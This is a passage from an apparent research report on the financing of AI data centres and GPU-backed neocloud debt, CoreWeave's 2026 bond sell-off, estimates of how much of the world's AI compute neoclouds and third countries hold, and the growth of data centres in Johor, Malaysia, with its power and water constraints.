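Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, finds signs that Nvidia is financing its customers in other ways too. They took an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45, and by the July quarter they owed Nvidia $63 billion. Nvidia also holds $101 billion of shares in the startups and neoclouds that buy its chips, according to Tunguz.

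Kress replies that most of the money comes from elsewhere, saying that venture capital investment in AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that about 70 per cent of it goes on compute (Fortune, 2026). In *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, Gerut (2026) presents the company's forecast of 70 per cent revenue growth for its next financial year as an answer to the critics.

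Nvidia's neocloud investments appear too small to be funding most of its sales to this group of customers. If buyers borrow 75 per cent of the purchase price, the $7 billion it has invested could support about $28 billion of purchases in total, much less than it sells to the group in one quarter. The venture money is a weaker defence, because much of it pays for compute that AI startups cannot yet afford from their own revenue, and Nvidia is itself an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic. The forecast shows only that Nvidia expects the spending to continue.

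A better criticism is that Nvidia's losses would all come at once. If demand for compute fell sharply, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its shares in neoclouds would lose value, and it might have to pay the neoclouds' landlords and buy their unsold capacity. A supplier that only sold chips for cash would just lose sales.

### What happens if a large customer leaves?

In the earlier example, a B300 costs $100,000 to put into service. Suppose a lender provides $75,000 of this at 8 per cent interest, repaid in equal yearly payments over five years, and the owner provides the other $25,000. The owner then owes the lender about $18,800 a year. As before, running costs are $14,300 a year and customers pay for 90 per cent of all hours.

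| Situation | Price per GPU-hour | Left after running costs | Left after paying the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer keeps paying | $4.55 | $21,600 | $2,800 |
| It leaves, and the GPU finds a new customer at the late-November 2026 price | $7.19 | $42,400 | $23,600 |
| It leaves after market prices have halved | $3.60 | $14,100 | $4,700 short |

Losing a customer during a shortage can be good for the chips' owner. A fall in rental prices does little harm while a contract lasts, unless the customer is strong enough to force a renegotiation. The greater danger is losing a customer when prices have fallen, which could easily happen because a slump in AI would hurt both customers and prices. Some neoclouds get most of their revenue from one or two customers, so losing just one in a slump could cause serious trouble.

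In the last row, the subsidiary first pays for power, staff and the building, because the GPU would earn nothing without them. The lender gets the remaining $14,100 a year and the owner gets nothing. At 8 per cent interest, five years of these payments are worth about $56,000 today. On these assumptions, the investment has lost about $44,000 of its $100,000. The owner bears the first $25,000 of the loss and the lender bears the other $19,000. If the GPU is still worth something after five years, the lender loses less.

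Holders of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds rank lower because their claim is on the parent company, which receives money from a subsidiary only after that subsidiary's lenders have had their share. A non-recourse loan limits the parent's losses, but the parent still loses the income it expected. Customers who have paid in advance may also have to claim their money back alongside other creditors, depending on their contracts. If the neocloud stops paying rent, either its landlord or a guarantor such as Google or Nvidia bears the loss.

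CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan is exposed to falling GPU rental prices even if every customer pays in full. In the example, the GPU has to earn about $4.20 an hour for the loan to be repaid on time. The H100 rented for $2.74 an hour four years after its launch, even during a shortage. Lenders can reduce this risk by requiring faster repayment during the three-year contracts.

The GPUs would probably keep running. The owner owes the debt whether or not they run, and electricity costs only about 18 cents per GPU-hour in the example. A new owner that bought the cluster cheaply could profit at rents that ruined the old one. Specialists interviewed in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) also think a sale, a change of control or an ordinary debt restructuring is more likely than a shutdown.

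Taking over a cluster is still harder than repossessing a building. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. If xAI defaults, the lenders may take over its 200,000-GPU cluster near Memphis and rent it out until they recover their money. But McNulty notes that about 9 per cent of data-centre GPUs fail each year and that a cluster needs a skilled team to keep it productive. If the team leaves, the cluster may be worth much less than the lenders expected.

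Feeley (2026) argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that the lasting value is in sites with a working power connection, and that the chips lose value faster than neoclouds repay their loans. The claim about chips fits the period from late 2023 to October 2025 fairly well, when H100 rents fell about 57 per cent, but it fits 2026 badly because rents rose. Feeley's claim about sites is stronger, since a new owner can replace old chips more easily than it can obtain a large power connection.

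Customers would notice a provider's failure even if the machines stayed on. According to one analyst Kulp quotes, a customer that only trains models can move to another provider with some delay, while moving a service in use is much harder. Another interviewee warns that spare capacity is so scarce that customers may have nowhere to move.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Borrowing had been getting cheaper before the sell-off. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the data-centre company Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7 per cent for a site that CoreWeave would use, compared with 10 per cent the previous November.

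Investors' mood worsened in mid-October. On 14 October CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5 per cent and its bonds fell for a second day. Bonds it had sold in June at 9.675 per cent now yielded about 15 per cent. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at the current price, so it rises as the price falls. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) puts the average yield for companies rated below investment grade at 8.41 per cent. Parekh reports that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell 15 to 20 per cent in a week.

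CoreWeave's debt was still under pressure on 6 November, when its 2032 bond yielded more than 16 per cent, according to a CNBC report cited in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026). At that yield, a bond that repays $100 costs about $77. CoreWeave's interest payments on its existing bonds stay the same, but at 16 per cent each new billion dollars of bonds would cost about $63 million a year more in interest than in June. The company has ruled out new unsecured debt for now, which leaves it more dependent on loans backed by chips and contracts.

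Investors can also insure a company's debt against default, using contracts called credit default swaps. In mid-October this cost about 10 per cent of the insured amount per year for CoreWeave, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), a Reuters report. The report translates this into a nearly 63 per cent chance of default within five years. Prior (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*, gives a record cost of 13.14 per cent on 25 November. A simple version of the calculation is:

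chance of default within five years = 1 − e^(−5 × yearly cost ÷ share of the debt lost in a default)

An insurance cost of 10 per cent implies a 63 per cent chance of default if lenders would lose half their money, and a 57 per cent chance if they would lose 60 per cent. At a cost of 13.14 per cent, the chances rise to 73 and 67 per cent. The two published percentages therefore seem to rest on different assumptions, and the increase in the insurance cost is more informative than either. Sellers of insurance also charge extra for taking the risk, so these figures probably overstate the chance of default that investors expect.

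Shareholders were more optimistic by then. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Stock Surges 18%* (Scott, 2026) contrasts a jump in the shares after the company's results with continued warning signs in its bonds. These reactions can both be reasonable, because shareholders keep the gains if CoreWeave's expansion succeeds, while bondholders get only interest and repayment, however well it goes.

Reporters gave several causes for the October fall but no single trigger. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) points to unexpectedly high US inflation, which pushed the yield on ten-year government bonds above 5.30 per cent. Government yields came back down the same day, so inflation cannot be the whole explanation. The article also mentions several delayed share offerings, including that of Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator backed by Nvidia. The Reuters report emphasises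 debt. CoreWeave owed about $50 billion and planned to spend $35–39 billion in 2026, on expected revenue of nearly $13 billion. EconoTimes gives its debt at the end of June as $35.6 billion, so either CoreWeave borrowed heavily after June or the two figures measure different things. In November, CNBC linked the further rise in borrowing costs to new political obstacles for data centres.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the company's contracted revenue kept growing. An analyst quoted by Phillips and Peck was more worried about refinancing, because companies that borrowed to build may have to replace their loans at much higher rates. A neocloud with years of signed contracts can still run out of cash if a large loan falls due when refinancing is difficult.

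Musk predicted in late October that many of the more than 200 neoclouds would die or merge, because lenders had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres. His company SpaceX competes with them and had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs. By early December no major neocloud appeared to have defaulted or restructured its debt, but lenders had become more cautious. According to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026), Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while the market for riskier bonds was on hold until after the US midterm elections. It will have to repay or replace the loan in 2027.

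## How much of the world's AI compute do neoclouds and third countries hold?

Neoclouds probably owned between 8 and 16 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nobody has a comparable figure for third countries. The five largest US hyperscalers own most of the chips, and most of the big sites that researchers have found are in the United States. But owners may rent their chips to others or keep them abroad, so rankings by owner, location and user differ.

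### Megawatts, chips and H100-equivalents

Companies usually give the size of a data centre in megawatts, a figure that can measure several things. The smallest measure is the rated power of the chips alone, which is 700 watts for an H100. IT power also includes the rest of the servers and the network. Epoch AI, the research institute that produces most public estimates of AI compute, puts this at 1,472 watts per H100 in the *Methodology* for its data on chip owners, based on CoreWeave's disclosures. Facility power adds cooling and other overheads, and is usually 20 to 50 per cent higher than IT power.

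Chip counts are easier to understand, but a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch therefore converts everything to H100-equivalents, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The speeds come from data sheets, and chips with the same rating can perform quite differently in practice. Epoch warns about this for Huawei's chips in particular.

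### Who owns the chips?

Epoch roughly estimates the number of chips sold from chip makers' reported revenue and estimated prices. It then assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. To divide Nvidia's chips among owners, it uses the company's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts' estimates of each customer's share. It calculates CoreWeave's fleet from the megawatts CoreWeave reports each quarter.

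The shares below combine data from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) with Epoch's estimates for individual companies. They assume a world total of 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the figure in Epoch's essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The last row is the remainder.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Millions of H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle) | 14.2 | 71% |
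| Chinese companies, official purchases only | just over 1 | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 | 17% |

Google owned about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total. The dataset covers the main chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Its biggest gap for this question is the last row, which includes every neocloud except CoreWeave, along with universities, national laboratories and companies that buy their own GPUs.

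The last row probably also includes smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. Counting the top of that range would raise Chinese companies' share from 5 to about 13 per cent. Neither percentage includes the chips they rent abroad.

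### Who uses them?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers used at the end of 2025. Epoch used the developers' statements about power where it could, and otherwise relied on financial filings, analysts' estimates and its research on data centres.

| Developer | Millions of H100e in use | 90% confidence interval | Main source of compute |
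|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own |

OpenAI comes first in this table but owned very little compute. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic used about 2.9 million H100e, almost all of it rented. Google DeepMind used only about a third of the compute Google owned. The rest went to Google's other products and its cloud customers, including Anthropic.

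The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, a little under 40 per cent of the 16 million that Epoch estimates were running worldwide. Epoch's estimate allows for the roughly three months that chips take to go from sale to operation. The dataset leaves out Chinese developers, smaller AI companies and the many businesses that use AI for things like choosing which adverts to show.

### Where are they?

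Epoch's data on owners do not include location, so Epoch keeps a separate database of large AI data centres. Its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. An AI data centre looks much like a warehouse from above, except for its cooling equipment, backup generators and substation. The number and size of the cooling fans indicate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much IT power it can support.

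Epoch AI's database of data centres had 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power in late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46 per cent of the world's running AI compute, but the figure could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. The database leaves out many sites smaller than 100 megawatts and doesn't always show who owns or uses the chips. Coverage is best in the United States and still growing elsewhere, so adding up the sites would not give a fair comparison between countries.

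An older Epoch dataset lists GPU clusters up to 2025. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* uses it to calculate that the United States had 77.6 per cent of the capacity with a known location, China had 10.8 per cent, and the rest of the world had under 12 per cent. However, the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of global cluster performance (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026), and clusters with secretive owners are less likely to be in it.

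Researchers at the University of Oxford instead count cloud regions, which are groups of connected data centres that a cloud company offers to customers as one location. They use the companies' websites and customer menus to identify which regions have AI chips. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, describes an early version of this method. A later census of nine cloud companies, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found 132 regions with AI chips across 33 countries, including 26 regions in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union.

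The same census gives a very different ranking by operator. US companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. At least 61 of the American-run regions must therefore be outside the United States.

The census shows which countries have any AI chips from the large public clouds, but not how many. A region counts once whether it has a hundred GPUs or a hundred thousand. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges this limitation in its version of the method. The census also leaves out most of the business this report describes, because none of the nine companies it covers is a neocloud.

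No dataset measures the third-country share directly, because the ones that give locations rarely identify the customer.

### From megawatts to chips at a site in Johor

DayOne Nusajaya is a large AI campus in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that it has 473 megawatts of IT power and uses H100 and B300 GPUs. Those megawatts can be converted to chips in three steps:

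1. Two buildings with 50 megawatts were running by the end of 2024, before the B300 went on sale. If they contain only H100s at 1,472 watts each, they have about 34,000 of them.
2. The other eight buildings have 423 megawatts. If they contain only B300s, which Epoch puts at 2,258 watts of IT power each, they have about 187,000.
3. Epoch counts a GPU of the B300's generation as about 2.5 H100e at a site in Texas. At that rate, the campus has 34,000 + 2.5 × 187,000, or about 502,000 H100e.

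Epoch's estimate for the site is 584,000 H100e, about 16 per cent higher. Epoch seems to assume that each B300 uses less power, since 1.9 kilowatts per chip would give almost the same result, but other assumptions affect the estimate more.

| Assumption | GPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| The three steps above | 221,000 | 502,000 |
| Each B300 uses 1.9 kilowatts | 257,000 | 591,000 |
| Every building contains H100s | 321,000 | 321,000 |
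| IT power is 1.4 times lower | 158,000 | 359,000 |
| IT power is 1.4 times higher | 310,000 | 703,000 |

The last two rows reflect Epoch's error analysis, which suggests that about 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking facility power for IT power can cause an error of the same size. If the 473 megawatts included cooling and other overheads that added 40 per cent to the IT power, the campus would have only 158,000 GPUs.

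A data centre with more chips can also have less compute. Filling the campus with H100s would give it 45 per cent more GPUs but 36 per cent less computing power, because the older chips do less computation per watt.

The estimate also depends on when the last four buildings start running. They account for 233 of the 473 megawatts, and Epoch could still see construction work around them in April 2026. Epoch allowed three months to finish building and three more to reach full capacity, so it counts them as running from October. If that schedule was too optimistic, its estimate for the site falls to 282,000 H100e. Cooling equipment also shows only how much computing a building could support, and some of the halls may not have their servers yet.

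Epoch does not know who owns the chips at Nusajaya. They may already be in the ownership data under some company's name, but nobody can match them to an entry.

### Capacity that appears twice

The Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, shows how several companies can count the same chips. Crusoe built it and sold 92.3 per cent of the joint venture that owns the campus to the investment firm Blue Owl, according to *Neoclouds* (measuredai, 2026). Oracle leases the buildings and installs its own GPUs, and OpenAI uses them. The site has 824 megawatts of IT power. If all four companies included it in their totals, adding those totals together would count it as 3.3 gigawatts.

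Epoch credits the chips to the cloud company that provides them, so Abilene counts as Oracle's. This avoids double counting within the ownership data, but adding the user data would count the same chips twice. National "sovereign AI" projects made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, but neoclouds own many of them, so adding the two categories together would also count some chips twice.

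For neoclouds, the most important case is Microsoft, which rents GPUs from them and then rents some of that capacity to its own customers. measuredai puts Microsoft at about 67 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Revenue is only a rough guide to GPU use, but if Microsoft used the same share of CoreWeave's GPUs, that would be about 570,000 H100e, or 3 per cent of the world total. Counting those chips as Microsoft's rather than CoreWeave's would cut CoreWeave's share from about 4 per cent to between 1 and 2 per cent.

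### Announced, under construction and running

Neoclouds often advertise capacity they don't have yet. In early 2026 CoreWeave had a little over 1 gigawatt running and more than 3.5 gigawatts under contract. Lambda had less than 100 megawatts running and was talking about having nearly 3 gigawatts by 2030.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, tracks GPUs in Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems, which include the GB200 and GB300. It counted 100,128 in operation, 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million announced, so only about 5 per cent of the total was running. The index must miss many working chips, because Epoch estimates that Abilene alone had about 100,000 GPUs of this generation by September 2025. Even so, adding announced GPUs to those in operation would greatly overstate running capacity.

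Some announced projects also fall through. CoreWeave had agreed to be the main tenant of a planned 2-gigawatt campus in Texas, but it pulled out when the developer, Poolside, missed the deadline for the first GPUs. Some of Malaysia's many planned projects may fall through too.

### What share do neoclouds and Southeast Asia have?

CoreWeave's 0.85 million H100e is the most certain part of the neocloud total. The other neoclouds' compute is part of the 3.4 million H100e belonging to everyone else. Epoch says neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips in this group, but doesn't give a number.

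If 1.6 million of those H100e went to China as smuggled chips and neoclouds own half of the rest, neoclouds have 1.7 million H100e, or 8 per cent of the world total. If smugglers took only 0.3 million and neoclouds own four-fifths of the rest, they have 3.2 million, or 16 per cent. Both estimates exclude 120,000 H100e owned by Tesla, which Epoch places in this group. The shares of half and four-fifths are guesses, so the range is rough.

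Revenue gives a partial check. Neoclouds took in $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026). That was equal to about 7.6 per cent of the whole cloud infrastructure market, which Synergy's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* puts at $119 billion for the quarter. By mid-2026 the figure was a little over 8 per cent, based on measuredai's estimate of $12 billion in quarterly neocloud revenue and the market total in Synergy's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026).

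These percentages are close to the low estimate, but partly by luck. The cloud market includes ordinary storage and databases, which makes neoclouds' share of AI compute look too small, but it leaves out the chips that Google and Meta use themselves, which has the opposite effect.

The neocloud share may have grown in 2026, since Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses nearly tripled in a year. But the hyperscalers' share of the world's compute rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculates, even though neoclouds were also growing very fast. Forecasts are little help. In October 2025, Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* (2025) predicted almost $180 billion of neocloud revenue in 2030, but the firm's forecast six months later implies about $250 billion.

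The data support only a rough minimum for Southeast Asia. The Nusajaya campus has 3 per cent of the IT power in Epoch's database. If the database covers 46 per cent of the world's compute, and power is a fair proxy for compute, the campus has about 1.4 per cent of the world's total. Given Epoch's uncertainty about its coverage, that estimate ranges from 0.9 to 2.4 per cent.

The region's full share must be higher, because Epoch lists another DayOne campus in Johor and misses many smaller sites, but it is probably still below 10 per cent. On the same assumptions, the world has about 34 gigawatts of AI data centres running, so a tenth would equal seven campuses the size of Nusajaya. Epoch's rankings show no larger site in the region, and its researchers include smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so they are unlikely to have missed that many.

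## Why did Malaysia attract so many data centres?

The Malaysian state of Johor had almost no data centres in 2020. By mid-2026 it had 1,110 megawatts of data centre capacity running, including part of the DayOne campus at Nusajaya. Companies started looking there when neighbouring Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. Johor could offer them large plots of land, plenty of electricity and a short link to Singapore's undersea cables, and Malaysia had good enough relations with both the United States and China to host customers from each. Electricity and water are now running short in places, and most of the income from the chips goes abroad.

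### How fast did Johor grow?

Most of the figures below measure IT power and come from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, as reported by Yaacob (2026) in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*. The end-2025 row is calculated backwards from Cushman & Wakefield's growth rates, and the end-2024 row comes from another consultancy, Knight Frank. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by the regional economic research office AMRO, gives Knight Frank's figure for running capacity as 396.9 megawatts. *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*, a Reuters report in The Star, gives it as 369.9, so two digits seem to have been swapped.

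| Date | Running in Johor (MW) | Under construction or planned (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 94 | no figure |
| End of 2024 | 370 or 397 | 899 |
| End of 2025 | about 895 | about 2,400 |
| Mid-2026 | 1,110 | 3,088 |

Builders had started work on only 602 of the 3,088 megawatts in the last row. Operators had announced the other 2,486 but may not have started construction. There was clearly demand in mid-2026, when only 0.7 per cent of Johor's colocation space was empty.

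Other estimates for Johor are much higher. The consultancy JLL expects the state to reach 7,000 megawatts, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) puts the pipeline alone at 8,542 megawatts. Both figures probably include projects at an earlier stage. Chandler's *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom* (2025) cites more than 1,500 megawatts for 2024, from the research firm DC Byte. That is about four times what Knight Frank found running, so it presumably includes unfinished sites.

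The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, gave the largest figure in November 2026, when he told reporters that Malaysia's 117 approved data centres could together draw up to 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Only 55 of the 117 were running (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). JLL expected the whole country to have 2,055 megawatts by the end of 2026 (Ong, *Malaysia’s data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*), less than a tenth of the minister's figure.

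### What drew companies to Johor?

Singapore is Southeast Asia's digital hub, but it has little land and imports power and water. By 2019 data centres were using 7 per cent of its electricity, and the government stopped approving new ones. It lifted the ban in January 2022 but kept strict conditions, and in 2024 it offered 300 megawatts of new capacity "in the near term". Johor added more than 212 megawatts in the first half of 2026. AMRO thinks Singapore's new scheme may suit some smaller operators but is less practical for hyperscalers.

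The ban explains why the boom began in Johor better than it explains the boom's size. More than 90 per cent of the capacity running in mid-2026 opened after 2023, when the ban was already over. Companies may have committed to some of those sites during the ban, but they were also looking for sites all over the world because of the rush for GPUs after ChatGPT's release.

Many undersea cables land in Singapore, and a data centre in Johor can connect to them cheaply and with little delay. Engineers can also cross the border from Singapore when something breaks. The short delay helps mainly with games, payments and video, which were the main business of data centres before the AI boom. As Chandler points out, customers who train AI models can come from anywhere in the world. That also means they can choose data centres in other countries.

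The price of land cannot matter much, although almost every account mentions that it is cheap. In the second quarter of 2026 developers bought three sites in Johor for between $1.4 million and $1.7 million an acre, according to Cushman & Wakefield. DayOne paid $98 million for 65 acres. Princeton Digital Group, a Singapore-based operator, is building a campus in the state for about $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, DayOne's land cost about as much as 10 megawatts of buildings. A large campus has hundreds of megawatts, and the chips cost several times as much as the buildings. The size of the plots is probably a bigger attraction, because former palm oil plantations offer hundreds of acres in one piece about an hour from Singapore.

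The same goes for electricity. Malaysia had the lowest average tariff of the five Southeast Asian economies that AMRO compared. A tariff change in July 2025 may raise data centres' bills by 10 to 14 per cent. That would add less than $200 a year to the cost of running a B300, a tiny fraction of its rent. The increase would matter more to an ordinary data centre, which has cheaper equipment and lower rents.

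A quick grid connection is worth far more to an AI company than a low electricity tariff. In 2023 the national electricity utility, Tenaga Nasional, launched a fast track for data centres called the Green Lane Pathway, which aims to connect them within 12 months, down from more than three years. Malaysia also had power stations to spare. Tenaga expected generating capacity to exceed peak demand by 28 to 36 per cent from 2024 to 2030.

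Malaysia offers data-centre companies generous tax breaks. A new company can choose a special income tax rate of 10 or 15 per cent, or an investment tax allowance of 60 or 100 per cent of what it spends on buildings and equipment. With a 60 per cent allowance, a company that spends 1 billion ringgit (about $245 million) can earn up to 600 million ringgit of profit before it pays income tax. The better rates depend on conditions such as hiring local staff and helping local suppliers. Some companies are also exempt from import duties.

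AMRO adds that Malaysia has few earthquakes, that investors trust its courts more than those of its neighbours, and that its approval process is more orderly than Indonesia's.

Chinese policy also helped. In 2021 China published a three-year plan that urged its data-centre operators to expand abroad, especially in countries that, like Malaysia, had joined its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. American companies were arriving at the same time. In the first nine months of 2026 the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each. The Singaporean figure is hard to interpret because a company based in Singapore may have owners or origins elsewhere.

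### Who builds the data centres and who uses them?

GDS Holdings, one of China's largest data-centre operators, opened a campus in Johor in 2023 through a Singapore-based subsidiary. GDS gradually reduced its stake in the subsidiary, which became an independent company called DayOne in January 2025. Lee Ting Han, a Johor official who coordinates data-centre development, told Reuters that Chinese firms were probably "rebranding" to attract a wider range of customers because of trade tensions. DayOne's chief executive said the company had always planned to separate from GDS because the two operate under different regulators.

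DayOne reported 390 megawatts in service in Johor at the end of January 2026, according to Epoch AI. If DayOne counts capacity the way Cushman & Wakefield does, it had more than 40 per cent of the state's total. In October 2026 seven banks doubled DayOne's financing for Johor to 30 billion ringgit, about $7.3 billion (Hsiao 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

Other foreign landlords include NTT from Japan, Equinix from the United States and Bridge Data Centres, a portfolio company of the American investment firm Bain Capital. Malaysian companies are more prominent as landowners. Johor's state-owned conglomerate, JCorp, owns Sedenak Tech Park, a 700-acre site where Princeton Digital and others have built. YTL, a private Malaysian group, has a data-centre site at Kulai.

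Data-centre users that have invested in Malaysia include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Google plans to spend $15 billion there. DC Byte describes Johor as a market where landlords build to order for regional technology companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Sea, a Singaporean games and shopping group. Some Chinese companies use Nvidia chips through intermediaries. The New York Times reported that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre.

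Much of this capacity has little to do with AI. At YTL's Kulai site, AI accounted for only 100 of 500 megawatts in 2025. Malaysia's other data-centre hub is the Klang Valley, around Kuala Lumpur, where 37 centres had a combined 107 megawatts in 2024, or about 3 megawatts each. Sites of that size mostly serve local businesses. Even in Johor, many servers run online shops and social media.

Nobody publishes the share of Johor's data centre capacity that is used for AI. Epoch AI counts 240 megawatts of AI capacity running at DayOne's Nusajaya campus in mid-2026, which is 22 per cent of Johor's total then. It excludes the campus's three oldest buildings, because the newer ones were reportedly the first in the region able to support large-scale AI computing. Johor has other AI sites, so the true share must be above a fifth. It is probably rising, because new buildings are far more likely than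 old ones to have the power and cooling that GPUs need.

### Is there enough power?

Malaysia has enough electricity for the next two years despite the data centres, according to Zulkifli (2026), in *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data*. The worrying forecasts are for later years.

Data centres used a record 9.3 per cent of Malaysia's power in one week of August 2026, and officials said the country had to fill a 9-gigawatt gap in gas-fired capacity by 2032, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026) reports that the research firm BMI expects Johor's new data centres to need about 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2031. That is a steady 3.4 gigawatts, or 18 per cent of Peninsular Malaysia's supply, compared with 6 per cent in 2026. They would use more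 than 90 per cent of the extra electricity that the peninsula is expected to generate over the period, leaving little for growth in homes and factories.

Malaysia's energy ministry forecasts that electricity demand will rise from 22.5 gigawatts in 2027 to 49.8 gigawatts in 2050, and that data centres' share will rise from 11 to 21 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). If those shares apply to those totals, data centres' demand would grow from about 2.5 to 10.5 gigawatts. That is about 8 of the 27 extra gigawatts, so most of the increase would come from other users, contrary to the headline.

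The ministry also seems to doubt that all the approved projects will happen. The 117 data centres could draw 23.5 gigawatts, more than the demand the ministry expects from the entire country in 2027 and over twice what it appears to expect from data centres in 2050. Some operators may have booked power they will never use. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign large electricity deals early to lock in the price, because the possible profit outweighs the penalty for not using the power. Johor now sets minimum levels of power use, which makes it more expensive to book power and not use it.

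BMI expects grid connections to be a tighter limit than power stations. Tenaga plans to spend 43 billion ringgit (about $10.5 billion) on the grid, but large grid projects usually take five to ten years. Developers can build data centres much faster than that. DayOne started clearing land at Nusajaya in June 2023 and had two AI buildings running by the end of 2024.

More of the electricity now comes from gas, as Daniele (2026) describes in *Malaysia’s gas-guzzling data centre boom clashes with its clean energy goals*. Johor increasingly expects new projects to have a renewable energy supply before it approves them.

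### Water and Johor's vetting committee

Chandler calls Malaysia one of the most water-stressed countries in the world, while AMRO ranks it among the least stressed in its region, with heavy rainfall and plenty of reservoirs. AMRO's description of the natural supply is more convincing, but data centres need water that has been treated and piped to the site. Malaysia's water regulator has warned that climate change and ageing infrastructure will cause widespread shortages within about five years, even without data centres. In October 2026, Johari told parliament that projects sometimes get approval without anyone considering the available water (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*).

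AMRO estimates that 100 megawatts of data centres need about 4.2 million litres of water a day. At that rate, the data centres already running in Johor need about 47 million litres a day, and the total would rise to about 176 million if all those under construction or planned were also running. Better cooling can reduce this a lot. NTT says it will use a closed circuit, and the Chinese operator ZDATA says its Johor data centre uses only treated wastewater.

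In late 2025 Johor banned two categories of data centre that can need as much as 50 million litres of water a day. At AMRO's rate, all the data centres running in the state would together use slightly less than that, so the ban probably affects few ordinary projects.

The state's vetting has had more effect. Johor set up a committee in 2024 to examine proposals. The committee rejected about 30 per cent of the applications submitted between June and October that year, mostly because applicants had not shown they would use power and water sustainably. Lee said approvals later became more common as companies learned what the committee wanted. The vetting therefore changed the design of projects more than it reduced their number. Johor's running capacity roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and mid-2026. The state has since tightened its efficiency standards.

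Residents complain about problems that the committee's standards do not cover, including noise, pylons and the value of their homes. Protests against a data-centre complex in southern Johor in early 2026 were the first of their kind in the country.

### What does Malaysia gain?

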